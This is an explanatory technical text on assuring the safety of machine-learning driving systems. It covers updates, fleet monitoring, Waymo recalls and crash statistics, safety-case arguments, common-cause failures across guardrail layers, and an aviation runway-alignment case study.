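This evidence applies to the version of the software that produced it. Suppose the developers update the driving model every month. A fleet of 1,000 vans driving nonstop covers 730,000 hours in a month, so a month without a collision gives an upper bound on the collision rate of 3 / 730,000 ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, about 40 times the target. If the count restarts with every update, further months of driving don't lower the bound.

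Some of the old evidence may still apply if the engineers can show that the van behaves as before. They could replay 100,000 recorded encounters, from about a million hours of driving, and find none in which the new version reacts worse. By the rule of three, the update could still have introduced failures in up to 3 of every 100,000 encounters, 30 times the van's budget. Replay also can't show what happens once the new version steers the van somewhere the old one didn't go.

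An update can weaken the evidence for parts that haven't changed. If the developers retrain the detector, it will miss different people. The 3,000 misses used to test the lidar brake came from the old detector, so the engineers need misses from the new one, even though the brake is the same.

Results from an earlier version can still reduce the amount of new testing. Luo and colleagues suggest treating them like simulated results. The engineers pair results from the old and new versions in similar situations and measure how strongly they correlate. If the correlation is weak, the old results have little influence on the estimate. In conservative Bayesian inference, the old record can support the prior, but the engineers have to lower their confidence to allow for the change. If a major update reduces that confidence from 90% to 50%, the van needs 32.7 million collision-free hours instead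 of 8.3 million.

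## Watching the machine in service and updating it

Once the vans are making deliveries, their operator can check the assumptions behind the pre-release estimates. The 1,000 vans each run 10 hours a day, or 70,000 hours a week in total. Even so, if the vans meet their target, serious pedestrian collisions will be almost three years apart, so the operator has to monitor more frequent events.

### Comparing service with the assumptions

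The expected counts below follow from the figures used so far, except for the last, which the operator would take from weather records.

| What the operator records | Expected each week | What a higher count may mean |
|---|---|---|
| The lidar brake stops for a person the detector missed | 7 | The detector is worse than it was in the tests |
| A child steps out in front of a van | 7 | The traffic model understates the danger |
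| The time to collision falls below 1 s | 70 | The vans brake too late |
| A van asks a remote assistant for help | 14,000 | The streets have changed |
| A van leaves its ODD, for example when snow begins | 5 | The depot sends vans out in unsuitable weather |

These counts vary by chance, so the operator needs a threshold for each. If the detector is as good as assumed, the lidar brake will stop for 15 or more missed people in about 0.6% of weeks. If the detector misses three times as many people as expected, the count has a 93% chance of reaching 15 in the first week, even though serious collisions would still be almost a year apart on average.

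The operator should decide in advance what happens at the threshold. It might limit the vans to 10 m/s, or keep them off the road in the conditions where the misses occurred. Some events justify action after a single occurrence. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove on. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), published by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, Waymo restricted driving that same day at times and places where flooding on fast roads was more likely. It did not yet have a final remedy when it filed the report in May.

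Deciding when to lift a restriction is harder. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into motorway construction zones. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. That remedy dealt with entry past closed ramps, but on 18 May seven cars near San Francisco drove between cones into lanes under construction. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software may have failed to recognise the zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted motorway driving again until it had found and addressed the causes, and resumed it on 25 June after a software update.

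Naveed and colleagues also describe concept drift, where the relationship between an input and the correct answer changes. Unlike distribution shift, it can occur without a change in the inputs. If a new law required vehicles to stop for a flashing light that they could previously pass, the camera images would look the same, but the van's old response would be wrong.

### Updating the estimates for each driving condition

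The operator can use CUBICS, which keeps a separate record for each combination of conditions, to update the failure estimates in service. Herd and colleagues propose collecting the data in shadow mode, where a component processes real sensor data but does not control the vehicle, or behind guardrails that make its errors harmless. For each condition, the estimated probability of a correct result is

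E = (r + aW) / (r + s + W),

where r is the number of successes and s the number of failures. The engineers choose a, the probability they assume before they have any data, and W, the weight of that assumption. If the van is only 80% certain that it is raining, a missed person adds 0.8 to the failures for rain and 0.2 to those for dry weather. CUBICS then combines the estimates according to how often each condition occurs.

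Herd and colleagues first tested this on 5,000 simulated events in eight conditions with known failure rates, and the estimates approached the true values. They then applied it to a neural network that finds objects in images from a public driving dataset. The table shows the results for people, with a = 0.5 and W = 2.

| Conditions | People found | People missed | Estimated detection rate | Uncertainty |
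|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.01% |
| Clear day | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.05% |
| Rainy night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.5% |
| Fog at dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 8.3% |

The overall figure looks precise but hides how poor the result is in fog. The fog result comes from only 22 people, so it also depends on the value the engineers assume for a. Changing a from 0.1 to 0.9 raises the result from 21.7% to 28.3%. The count gives a distant, half-hidden person the same weight as a person nearby in plain view, so none of these rates is the chance of missing someone in the vehicle's path.

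CUBICS needs both the conditions and the correct answer. When Herd and colleagues deliberately assigned some clear-day results to fog, the detector appeared better in fog than it was. They also used images that people had already labelled, which an operator doesn't have. The van's operator could label some encounters afterwards. If the van first detected a person at 15 m, the recording may show that the person was visible at 35 m. But if the van never detected a person, there would be no detection to point the operator to that part of the recording.

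Another problem is that CUBICS gives old evidence the same weight as new evidence. Suppose the van's detector has missed 100 of 100,000 people in rain, and an update makes it miss 1 in 100. After another 1,000 encounters with 10 misses, the record still shows a miss rate of about 0.11%, although the true rate is now 1%. Herd and colleagues leave the discounting of old evidence to future work. Until that is done, the operator should start a new record after each update to the detector.

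### Requalifying a changed model

A new version of the driving model has to qualify for release again. For the van, the procedure could be:

1. Repeat the scenario tests, and add scenarios that resemble the failure the update is meant to cure.
2. Search for situations in which the new version fails and the old one does not.
3. Redo whatever depends on the old network, including proofs, alarm thresholds and the tests of the lidar brake on the detector's misses.
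4. Run the new version in shadow mode and examine the cases in which it would have acted differently.
5. Install it in a few vans, and add more only while the weekly counts stay below their thresholds.

The last step limits the harm from a fault that the earlier steps don't catch. Suppose an update causes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours of driving. Ten vans, which together drive 700 hours a week, would have a 7% chance of revealing it in a week. A hundred vans would have a 50% chance, and the full fleet would make the error about seven times a week. If the engineers need two weeks to correct the fault after the first error, the full fleet would make about 14 more errors, while a hundred vans would make one or two. Returning to the old version is faster than correcting the fault, but it brings back the failure that the update fixed.

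### The school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped for such buses and then drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes this to a software release of 20 August that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do.

The cars already had a feature that kept them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way, and the car moved off. The feature had not changed, so a test of the new prediction module alone could easily have missed the fault.

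Waymo's own monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, about a week after the release had reached most of the fleet. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around a school bus that month. Media reports prompted NHTSA to open a federal investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), on 17 October. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 illegal passes, one of them while a student was still in the road.

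In October, Waymo's engineers analysed why such events had become more frequent and found the cause. They installed a software fix in stages between 5 and 17 November, eight weeks after the first known case. The recall, a formal notice of a safety defect, followed on 10 December and covered 3,067 vehicles. All of them already had the new software, so none had to go to a garage.

The district had asked Waymo to stop driving during school transport hours, from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and 3 to 7 in the afternoon. Waymo refused, a district spokesperson said in CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). Pausing for eight hours a day would have been costly, but it would have kept the cars away from most school buses while engineers worked on the fault.

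In KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025), Waymo's safety chief Mauricio Peña said the company believed the update had made the cars better than human drivers in this respect. But the district reported a twentieth citation by 1 December and said it came after the correction. In its filing, Waymo links only 12 citations to the recalled fault. The two counts may cover different events, but the gap suggests the fault did not cause all the illegal passes.

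A case on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, says that an empty Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin and prompted a remote assistant to confirm whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The new software may have worked as intended, since the car stopped and requested confirmation, but the remote assistant, who was the guardrail for resolving the doubt, gave the wrong answer.

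In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, a period that includes the summer holidays.

The correction therefore did not end the illegal passes, although it may have fixed the fault that Waymo identified. Peña's comparison with human drivers is plausible, since five other vehicles passed the same bus on 12 January. Checking it would require knowing how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars encounter, which the company's recall filing does not give.

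### Waymo's crash record

None of these passes led to a collision, so they don't affect Waymo's crash statistics. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same cities.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
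| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The benchmark predicts about 58 crashes with serious injury or death over this distance, and Waymo's cars had about three. The approximate 95% confidence interval for the reduction is 85% to 99%, which is wide because there were so few crashes. For crashes with any injury, the benchmark predicts about 1,024 and Waymo's cars had about 183, so the interval is narrower, at 79% to 85%. Both intervals treat the benchmark as exact, so the real uncertainty is larger.

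The improvement varies with the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with the 404 predicted by the benchmark, and 7 with pedestrians, compared with 93. The reduction was smallest for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 compared with 169. An earlier peer-reviewed paper by Kusano and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern over 56.7 million miles. Waymo's summary of it gives reductions of 96% for injury crashes at junctions and 92% for those with pedestrians.

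Waymo's researchers built the benchmark from police-reported crashes and total mileage for passenger vehicles in each city, leaving out motorways. They then gave more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. Because many minor crashes are never reported to the police, they also raised the injury-crash rate for human drivers, assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

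The choice of city matters more. Waymo's injury crash rate is similar in San Francisco (0.67 per million miles) and Phoenix (0.56), but the human benchmark is 6.71 in San Francisco and only 1.95 in Phoenix. The reduction is therefore 90% in San Francisco and 71% in Phoenix. A company that moved its fleet to more dangerous streets could report a larger reduction without improving its cars.

Analysts also caution that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The benchmark allows for this by using similar roads, but the result doesn't extend to other places or to the motorways where Waymo's cars entered construction zones. Critics also point out that Waymo narrowed its public website to the more severe outcomes in June 2025 (Waymo, 2025). The company replies that these outcomes matter most for safety and that figures for minor collisions can still be downloaded.

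Empty cars are a more serious difficulty, because they have fewer people in them to injure. Jang (2026) studied federal crash reports from all operators of automated cars in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* and found that 52% of driverless crashes involved a car without passengers. Among more severe crashes, 28% of driverless crashes injured someone, compared with 66% of crashes with human drivers. When Jang counted only occupied driverless cars, the driverless share rose to 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the difference. However, they can't explain the reduction in pedestrian injuries, and they should have much less effect on airbag deployment in any vehicle, where the reduction is also 82%.

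Other data support the general result. Jang cites a 2026 analysis by Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which Waymo lists among its research partners. The analysis found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would report to the police. Insurance claims don't depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Compared with recent cars that have modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%. The claims study was a collaboration between Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, so it was not fully independent either.

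### Other fleets and fatal crashes

US operators of driverless cars must report their crashes to NHTSA, but few publish how far their cars drive, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for most fleets. Jang compared the mix of crash types instead. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. For single-vehicle crashes, the share was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large.

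A type of crash can make up a smaller share of the total without becoming less frequent. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, 20 of them while turning across traffic. If a driverless fleet has 200 crashes over the same distance, 20 of them while turning across traffic, the share falls from 20% to 10% even though the total has doubled.

The reports are also easy to misread. Waymo enters "none" as the type of driver for its driverless cars, while Cruise entered a remote operator, so a search for "none" in the years 2021 to 2024 returns 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company. A tow is a poor sign of severity, because operators also tow barely damaged cars that can't continue on their own. Operators write the crash descriptions, which can affect who appears to have caused a collision. In 26 crashes, the recorded damage indicated that the automated car had struck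 the other vehicle, but a language model given only the descriptions classified seven that way.

Deaths are still too rare to give a useful estimate of the death rate, even for Waymo. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the rate for human drivers in the US at about 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, there would be three or four deaths over the distance Waymo has driven. If Waymo's cars had been involved in one death, the 95% interval would run from 0.01 to 2.1 per 100 million miles, which includes the human rate. Even with no deaths, the upper bound would be about 1.1. The national rate is also the wrong benchmark for city streets, because it includes motorways and country roads.

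Waymo's cars drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. At that pace, they would take more than 40 years to drive the 8.8 billion miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated are needed to estimate a death rate to within 20%.

### What fleet records show about guardrails

A crash rate measures the whole machine. If the van fleet has few collisions, the detector may be excellent, the lidar brake may be correcting its mistakes, or pedestrians may be keeping out of the way. Studies of emergency braking were able to compare cars with and without the system, but every van in the fleet has the same guardrails, so their effect can't be measured that way.

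The operator can estimate how many collisions a guardrail prevents by logging each intervention and replaying it in closed-loop simulation with the guardrail switched off. Suppose that in one month a van's lidar brake stops it for 30 people the detector missed. In 20 of the replays, the detector finds the person slightly later and the van still stops in time. In seven, the person walks clear. In the remaining three, the van hits the person. The brake therefore prevented about three collisions, not 30, provided the simulated pedestrians behave as the real ones would have. The operator also has to count the times the brake stopped the van unnecessarily and another vehicle ran into it.

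Rear-end crashes can help reveal such needless braking. In the more severe ones in Jang's data, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them from behind, while human drivers did both equally often. That could mean that driverless cars rarely run into others, or that they brake so abruptly that others run into them. Jang found no sign of abrupt braking in how often the cars were stationary at impact, but that evidence is indirect. A log of every emergency stop and its cause would be better evidence.

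Public records contain more about guardrails that failed than about those that worked. The filings show that the car at the flooded road had detected the water but did not stop, and that the car in Austin had sent a request for help and received a wrong answer. When a guardrail prevents a crash, there is no crash report, so outsiders learn of it only if the operator publishes its logs.

Records of interventions also leave out the cases in which no guardrail reacted. If the detector and the lidar brake both miss a child who then jumps out of the van's way, the van's log shows nothing unusual. The operator needs other sources to find these cases, such as complaints from the public, police citations and, as in Austin, the cameras on school buses.

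## Judging whether the guardrails together are enough

Fleet logs don't show the people whom every layer missed, so the van's developers can't use a lack of recorded misses to prove that its guardrails are sufficient. They have to argue it in a safety case, and an independent assessor then looks for flaws in the argument.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that can turn out to be false. Evidence is a test result, proof or record, and the argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. The core of the van's safety case might be:

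| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The van has to brake for a person at most once in 10 hours | Counts from recorded drives |
| The detector misses at most 1 in 1,000 of these people | 3,000 encounters without a miss |
| The lidar brake misses at most 1 in 1,000 of the people the detector missed | 3,000 staged misses, all of which the brake handled |

The main claim is at most one serious pedestrian collision in ten million hours, and the argument for it is the multiplication 0.1 × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷.

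The assessor looks for defeaters, which are facts that would make a claim false or stop the evidence from supporting it. If the engineers counted the same pedestrian several times, the evidence is weaker than it looks. If they staged all 3,000 misses on a dry track, the test result is correct but is little evidence of how the van performs in heavy rain. And if the van can injure someone while pulling over, the main claim may be false even though all three claims in the table are true, which makes this defeater easy to overlook.

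One way to find such gaps is to assume that the main claim is false and work out how that could have happened. The Cruise accident, for example, would suggest that pulling over could be dangerous. The developers then have to answer this defeater (a reason the claim might be false) with evidence, change the van or narrow the claim. They should also record the defeaters they rejected and why, since an update may make one of them true.

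Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish assurance from improvement. Halving the detector's miss rate makes the van safer, but it does not show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. They also point out that complex systems often fail because parts that each meet their requirements interact unexpectedly, and that engineers overlook these interactions when they draw the system's boundary too narrowly. The backlog of requests in the San Francisco power cut was a failure of this kind.

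*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), by McDermid and others, therefore proposes a safety case for the whole system, including its social and ethical effects. For the van, the case would also cover the remote assistants, the depot staff who clean the sensors, and how risk is divided between children and adults.

### Which stage catches which failure

The ratings below are rough judgements for a machine like the van, assuming that its engineers do competent work at every stage.

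| Failure | Design time | Runtime | Validation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing requirement | Sometimes caught, by hazard analysis | Sometimes caught, by a brake that reacts to anything solid | Usually missed, because tests follow the requirements |
| Data gap | Sometimes caught, by counting examples of each condition | Sometimes caught, by comparing sensors | Sometimes caught, unless the test data have the same gap |
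| Misread familiar object | Sometimes prevented, by better training data | Sometimes caught, but not by a monitor for unfamiliar inputs | Usually caught if the error is frequent |
| Unfamiliar input | Usually missed | Sometimes caught, with false alarms | Usually missed, because nobody knew to test it |
| Sensor fault | Sometimes tolerated, after training on degraded images | Usually caught, if the signal freezes or disappears | Sometimes caught, by fault injection |
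| Unsafe command | Sometimes prevented, by limits on the output | Usually caught, if the measured surroundings are right | Sometimes caught, by searching for failures |
| Bad fallback | Sometimes caught, by rating the states the van can reach | Usually missed, because few layers remain | Sometimes caught, by forcing the van to stop its task |
| Faulty update | Usually missed | Sometimes caught, if an older guardrail still works | Sometimes caught, by repeating the tests |

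For five of the eight failures, no stage usually catches the problem. Three stages that each catch it sometimes may still be enough together, but only if they don't all depend on the same knowledge. For example, engineers may use a single list of road users to decide which images to collect, which alarms to calibrate and which scenarios to simulate. If electric scooters are not on the list, all three stages can miss them.

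*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) reports an experiment on how much runtime monitors help in vision-based aircraft landing. Without a monitor, the score for remaining hazard was 0.202. Adding one monitor for the operational design domain (ODD) and another for unfamiliar inputs reduced it by 37%, to 0.127. But the score for lost availability rose from zero to 0.275, partly because the monitor for unfamiliar inputs rejected images that the model could have handled.

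In this experiment, different kinds of monitor mostly caught different errors, so their combined benefit was nearly the sum of their separate benefits. On deliberately corrupted images, however, adding a monitor for the model's own limits to the one for unfamiliar inputs seemed to bring almost no further benefit. An assessor should therefore check which errors each extra monitor catches that the others miss, rather than count the monitors.

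### When one cause defeats two layers

The multiplication in the van's safety case is correct only if the lidar brake handles 999 of every 1,000 people the detector misses. Suppose the brake stopped the van too often for spray and drifting leaves, so the engineers made it wait until the camera also shows an obstacle. Low sun that blinds the camera can now make both the detector and the brake fail.

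If this happens in 5% of the detector's misses, the collision rate is

0.1 × 10⁻³ × 0.05 = 5 × 10⁻⁶ an hour,

or fifty times the target. The fleet of 1,000 vans would have a serious collision about every 20 days. This is a common-cause failure, and improving the lidar brake in other conditions barely helps. If the brake missed 1 in 10,000 of the remaining people instead of 1 in 1,000, the collision rate would fall by less than 2%.

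Two layers can fail together even when neither affects the other. Suppose 5% of encounters take place in low sun, where each layer misses 1% of people. In other light, the detector misses 0.05% and the brake 0.01%. Over all encounters, the detector then misses about 0.1% and the brake about 0.06%. Multiplying these averages gives a collision rate of about 6 × 10⁻⁸ an hour, safely below the target. But most failures of both layers are concentrated in low sun, and the true rate is

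0.1 × (0.05 × 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.0005 × 0.0001) ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁷ an hour,

five times the target. Bloomfield and Rushby consider it naive to multiply the failure rates of diverse layers for this kind of reason.

### Looking for what the layers share

The assessor can trace each of two layers from the sensor to the brakes and list everything that layer depends on. If something on both lists fails, both layers could fail.

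The sensors' mountings, power supply, clock and cleaning system matter as well as the sensors themselves. Suppose the camera and the lidar sit on the same bracket and a knock turns it sideways by 1°. A person 30 m ahead then appears about 0.5 m to one side of their true position. Both sensors give the same wrong position, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error, and the van may calculate that a person standing in its path is beside the path.

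Possenti and colleagues include such calibration faults in their classification, along with combinations of faults, which earlier work had hardly covered. Their fault-injection software has 94 routines for cameras, lidar and radar, each with four severity levels. An assessor could use it to degrade two sensors at once. Their examples show how the sensor data change but don't measure how often a vehicle would fail to detect a person.

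Possenti and colleagues also point out that combining sensors can hide the effect of a degraded sensor without identifying it. Poor light hardly affects radar, for example, so a van with radar might drive normally while its camera is nearly blind. It would then have one fewer layer than the developers claim, and nobody would know until the radar failed as well.

Training data can create the same weakness in networks from different developers. If two developers bought labels from a firm that didn't label people in wheelchairs, both networks may learn to ignore them. The networks may also share a weakness because both developers started from the same publicly available network. The assessor therefore needs to know where the data and the starting network came from, not just which company delivered the product.

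A map error can cause the same mistake in several layers. If the map puts the edge of a lane in the wrong place, the planner, the ODD monitor and the fallback may all use the wrong edge.

Shared assumptions are harder to find because they don't appear in a wiring diagram. Suppose the planner, the lidar brake and the simulator are all designed for a van that brakes at 6 m/s². With worn brakes the van manages only 5 m/s², so it needs 30 m to stop from 15 m/s. The lidar brake still triggers only when the obstacle is 26.25 m away, and the van hits it at about 6 m/s (22 km/h). Simulator tests don't reveal the problem because the simulated van still brakes at 6 m/s² and stops every time.

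Checking a model with an exact copy of itself is the weakest arrangement. If both receive the same image, both miss the same child. The copy can reveal a fault in one of the computers, but it doesn't protect against a functional insufficiency, so the van's collision rate would be 10⁻⁴ an hour, or one collision a day across the fleet. An ensemble trained on the same examples helps only somewhat. According to *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), engineers can't rely on a model's raw confidence scores to detect its failures.

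Independence is much easier to disprove than to prove. If the lidar brake fails in 5% of the detector's misses, testing it on 60 natural misses has a 95% chance of exposing at least one failure. If it fails in only 1 in 1,000, the chance is about 6%. An assessor who sees one failure in 60 therefore has good reason to doubt the claim of independence, while 60 successes are far from proving it.

### A runway system with three networks

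A study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), shows how these questions apply to a complete design. It examines a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the centre of the runway after touchdown, and assumes that the system needs assurance level A, the strictest. The study does not represent FAA policy.

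The system has cameras on the nose and both wings. A separate neural network processes each camera's images to estimate the aircraft's heading and distance from the centreline. An input filter rejects images taken in conditions the network was not trained for, and the flight management system combines the three networks' estimates.

The safety argument has to establish three properties:

- Intent means that the requirements correctly and completely describe what the system should do.
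- Correctness means that the system meets those requirements in foreseeable conditions.
- Innocuity means that any part the requirements don't call for has no unacceptable effect.

Nobody can point to the part of a neural network that corresponds to a particular requirement, so Paul and colleagues approach innocuity indirectly. The developers identify every way the network could contribute to an accident, then write a requirement to address each one, either for the network or for a later part of the system. This argument works only if the list is complete, which Paul and colleagues acknowledge is hard to prove in a real environment.

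An assessor could find several other defeaters. The example requirements cover the aircraft's heading but not its distance from the centreline, and they specify no permitted error. The training images come from a simulator and show one runway from a camera on the right wing, although the design has three camera positions. The network's squared error is also about four to six times as large at night as in the other conditions, even though the training data include about 45,000 night images.

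The three networks are supposed to protect against such errors. If each failed in 1 of 1,000 landings and the failures were independent, all three would fail together in one landing in a billion. But if just 1% of each network's failures happened because darkness made all three fail at once, the rate would be one in 100,000. The flight management system would announce a fault only after all three results had disagreed for ten consecutive cycles. If all three networks made the same error at night, their results would agree and the system would not announce a fault.

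Rejecting doubtful images doesn't solve this, because losing the steering information is as serious as receiving wrong information. Paul and colleagues classify both as catastrophic. A filter that rejected every night image would therefore need a backup that works at night.

The study is still useful because it connects a network's error to its effect on the aircraft and shows what the developers would have to prove. It doesn't provide the evidence for a finished safety case, and it leaves a later part of the system to handle errors on unfamiliar but acceptable images. Paul and colleagues explain that the training data usually can't show during operation whether the network's answer on such an image is right.

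### Trust the model or guard it?

Bloomfield and Rushby describe two views on making a machine with a learned model safe. In the dependability view, engineers trust the model as little as possible and guard it with simpler parts, as they have long done with bought-in software of uncertain quality. In the trustworthiness view, they assure the model itself through careful training, internal guardrails and examination. Bloomfield and Rushby favour the first but accept that most systems will need some of both.

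If the van's safety case takes credit for only the detector or only the lidar brake, the failure budget allows that one system to miss at most one person in a million. Showing this by driving alone would take 30 million hours.

The main argument for the simpler part is that engineers can understand how it works, so they don't have to rely on test driving alone. For example, they can prove geometrically which obstacles a lidar program will find. Bloomfield and Rushby think engineers can't currently understand learned models this well, and they regard proposals for guaranteed safe AI as speculative. They also say that people who try to assure the model often misjudge the possible harm and the confidence needed.

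Fenn and colleagues found no broadly accepted way to determine the failure rates of learned components that matter for safety. They mention one team that claimed to have done so for an aviation system but did not release an explanation of its method for wider scrutiny.

The best argument for assuring the model is that a guard can't prevent an accident if it can't perceive the danger. The lidar brake can react to a child in the road, but it can't recognize the flashing lights on a school bus that require the van to wait. A guard that could recognize those lights would probably need a learned model too, which is why Bloomfield and Rushby propose several layers of guards.

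End-to-end driving makes the choice harder. Fenn and colleagues treat it as a single channel, where one function has to meet all the safety requirements. They think this might be acceptable where those requirements are minimal, but probably not where they are moderate or high, so by their standard the van needs a guard.

A guard can still check an end-to-end model's trajectory against lidar, so the dependability view works well for solid obstacles. But if the model provides no object list, the guard needs its own perception of everything it is meant to protect, and only the model protects whatever the guard can't perceive.

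The developers can settle the dispute separately for each hazard. For a solid obstacle within range of the lidar, they can rely mainly on the brake and only a little on the model. For a stopped school bus, they may have to rely almost entirely on the model, so they need direct evidence of how often it fails. Without that evidence, they can keep the van away from school buses, for instance by not operating it during school transport hours.

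In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, a paper for a 2026 safety symposium, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) take a position between the two views. They keep conventional safety assurance and extend it where learned systems make the argument uncertain. They first analyse what causes the uncertainty, then combine methods that address different causes within one framework. They expect this to narrow the gap with conventional systems, which is a modest and probably realistic claim.

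### Questions for the assessor

The assessor can't repeat all the developers' work, but can ask for the evidence on which the argument depends.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Which hazards have no requirement? | The hazard analysis, compared with accidents and near misses in other fleets |
| Which conditions are rare or absent in the training data? | Counts of separate encounters for each condition, with the miss rate for each |
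| What does the proof cover? | The exact property, the set of inputs, and a check on the van's own computer |
| How often does the second layer fail when the first has failed? | Tests on the detector's actual misses, sorted by cause |
| What do the layers share? | A list of each layer's sensors, data, maps, assumptions and suppliers, and tests that disable or falsify the shared items |
| Does an alarm leave enough time? | The measured delay from the fault to braking, and the stopping distance on the worst permitted road |
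| Is the fallback safe after a collision or a citywide failure? | Tests with a person under the van, and a trial of the remote service at peak demand |
| Can the simulator reproduce the failures that matter? | Real and simulated runs of the same dangerous events, staged safely with dummies |
| Does the evidence apply to the current software? | The version used for each test, and new results for everything an update could affect |
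| Who can restrict or stop the fleet, and when? | Written thresholds, the names of those responsible, and records of a drill |

Developers can sometimes deal with a missing answer by restricting when the van operates. Suppose they can't show how often low sun defeats both layers. If all the shared failures in the 5% example occur in low sun, keeping the van off the road at those times brings the collision rate back to about 10⁻⁷ an hour. The developers would then have to show that the van can detect low sun early enough to stop safely, including on streets where the sun suddenly appears between buildings.
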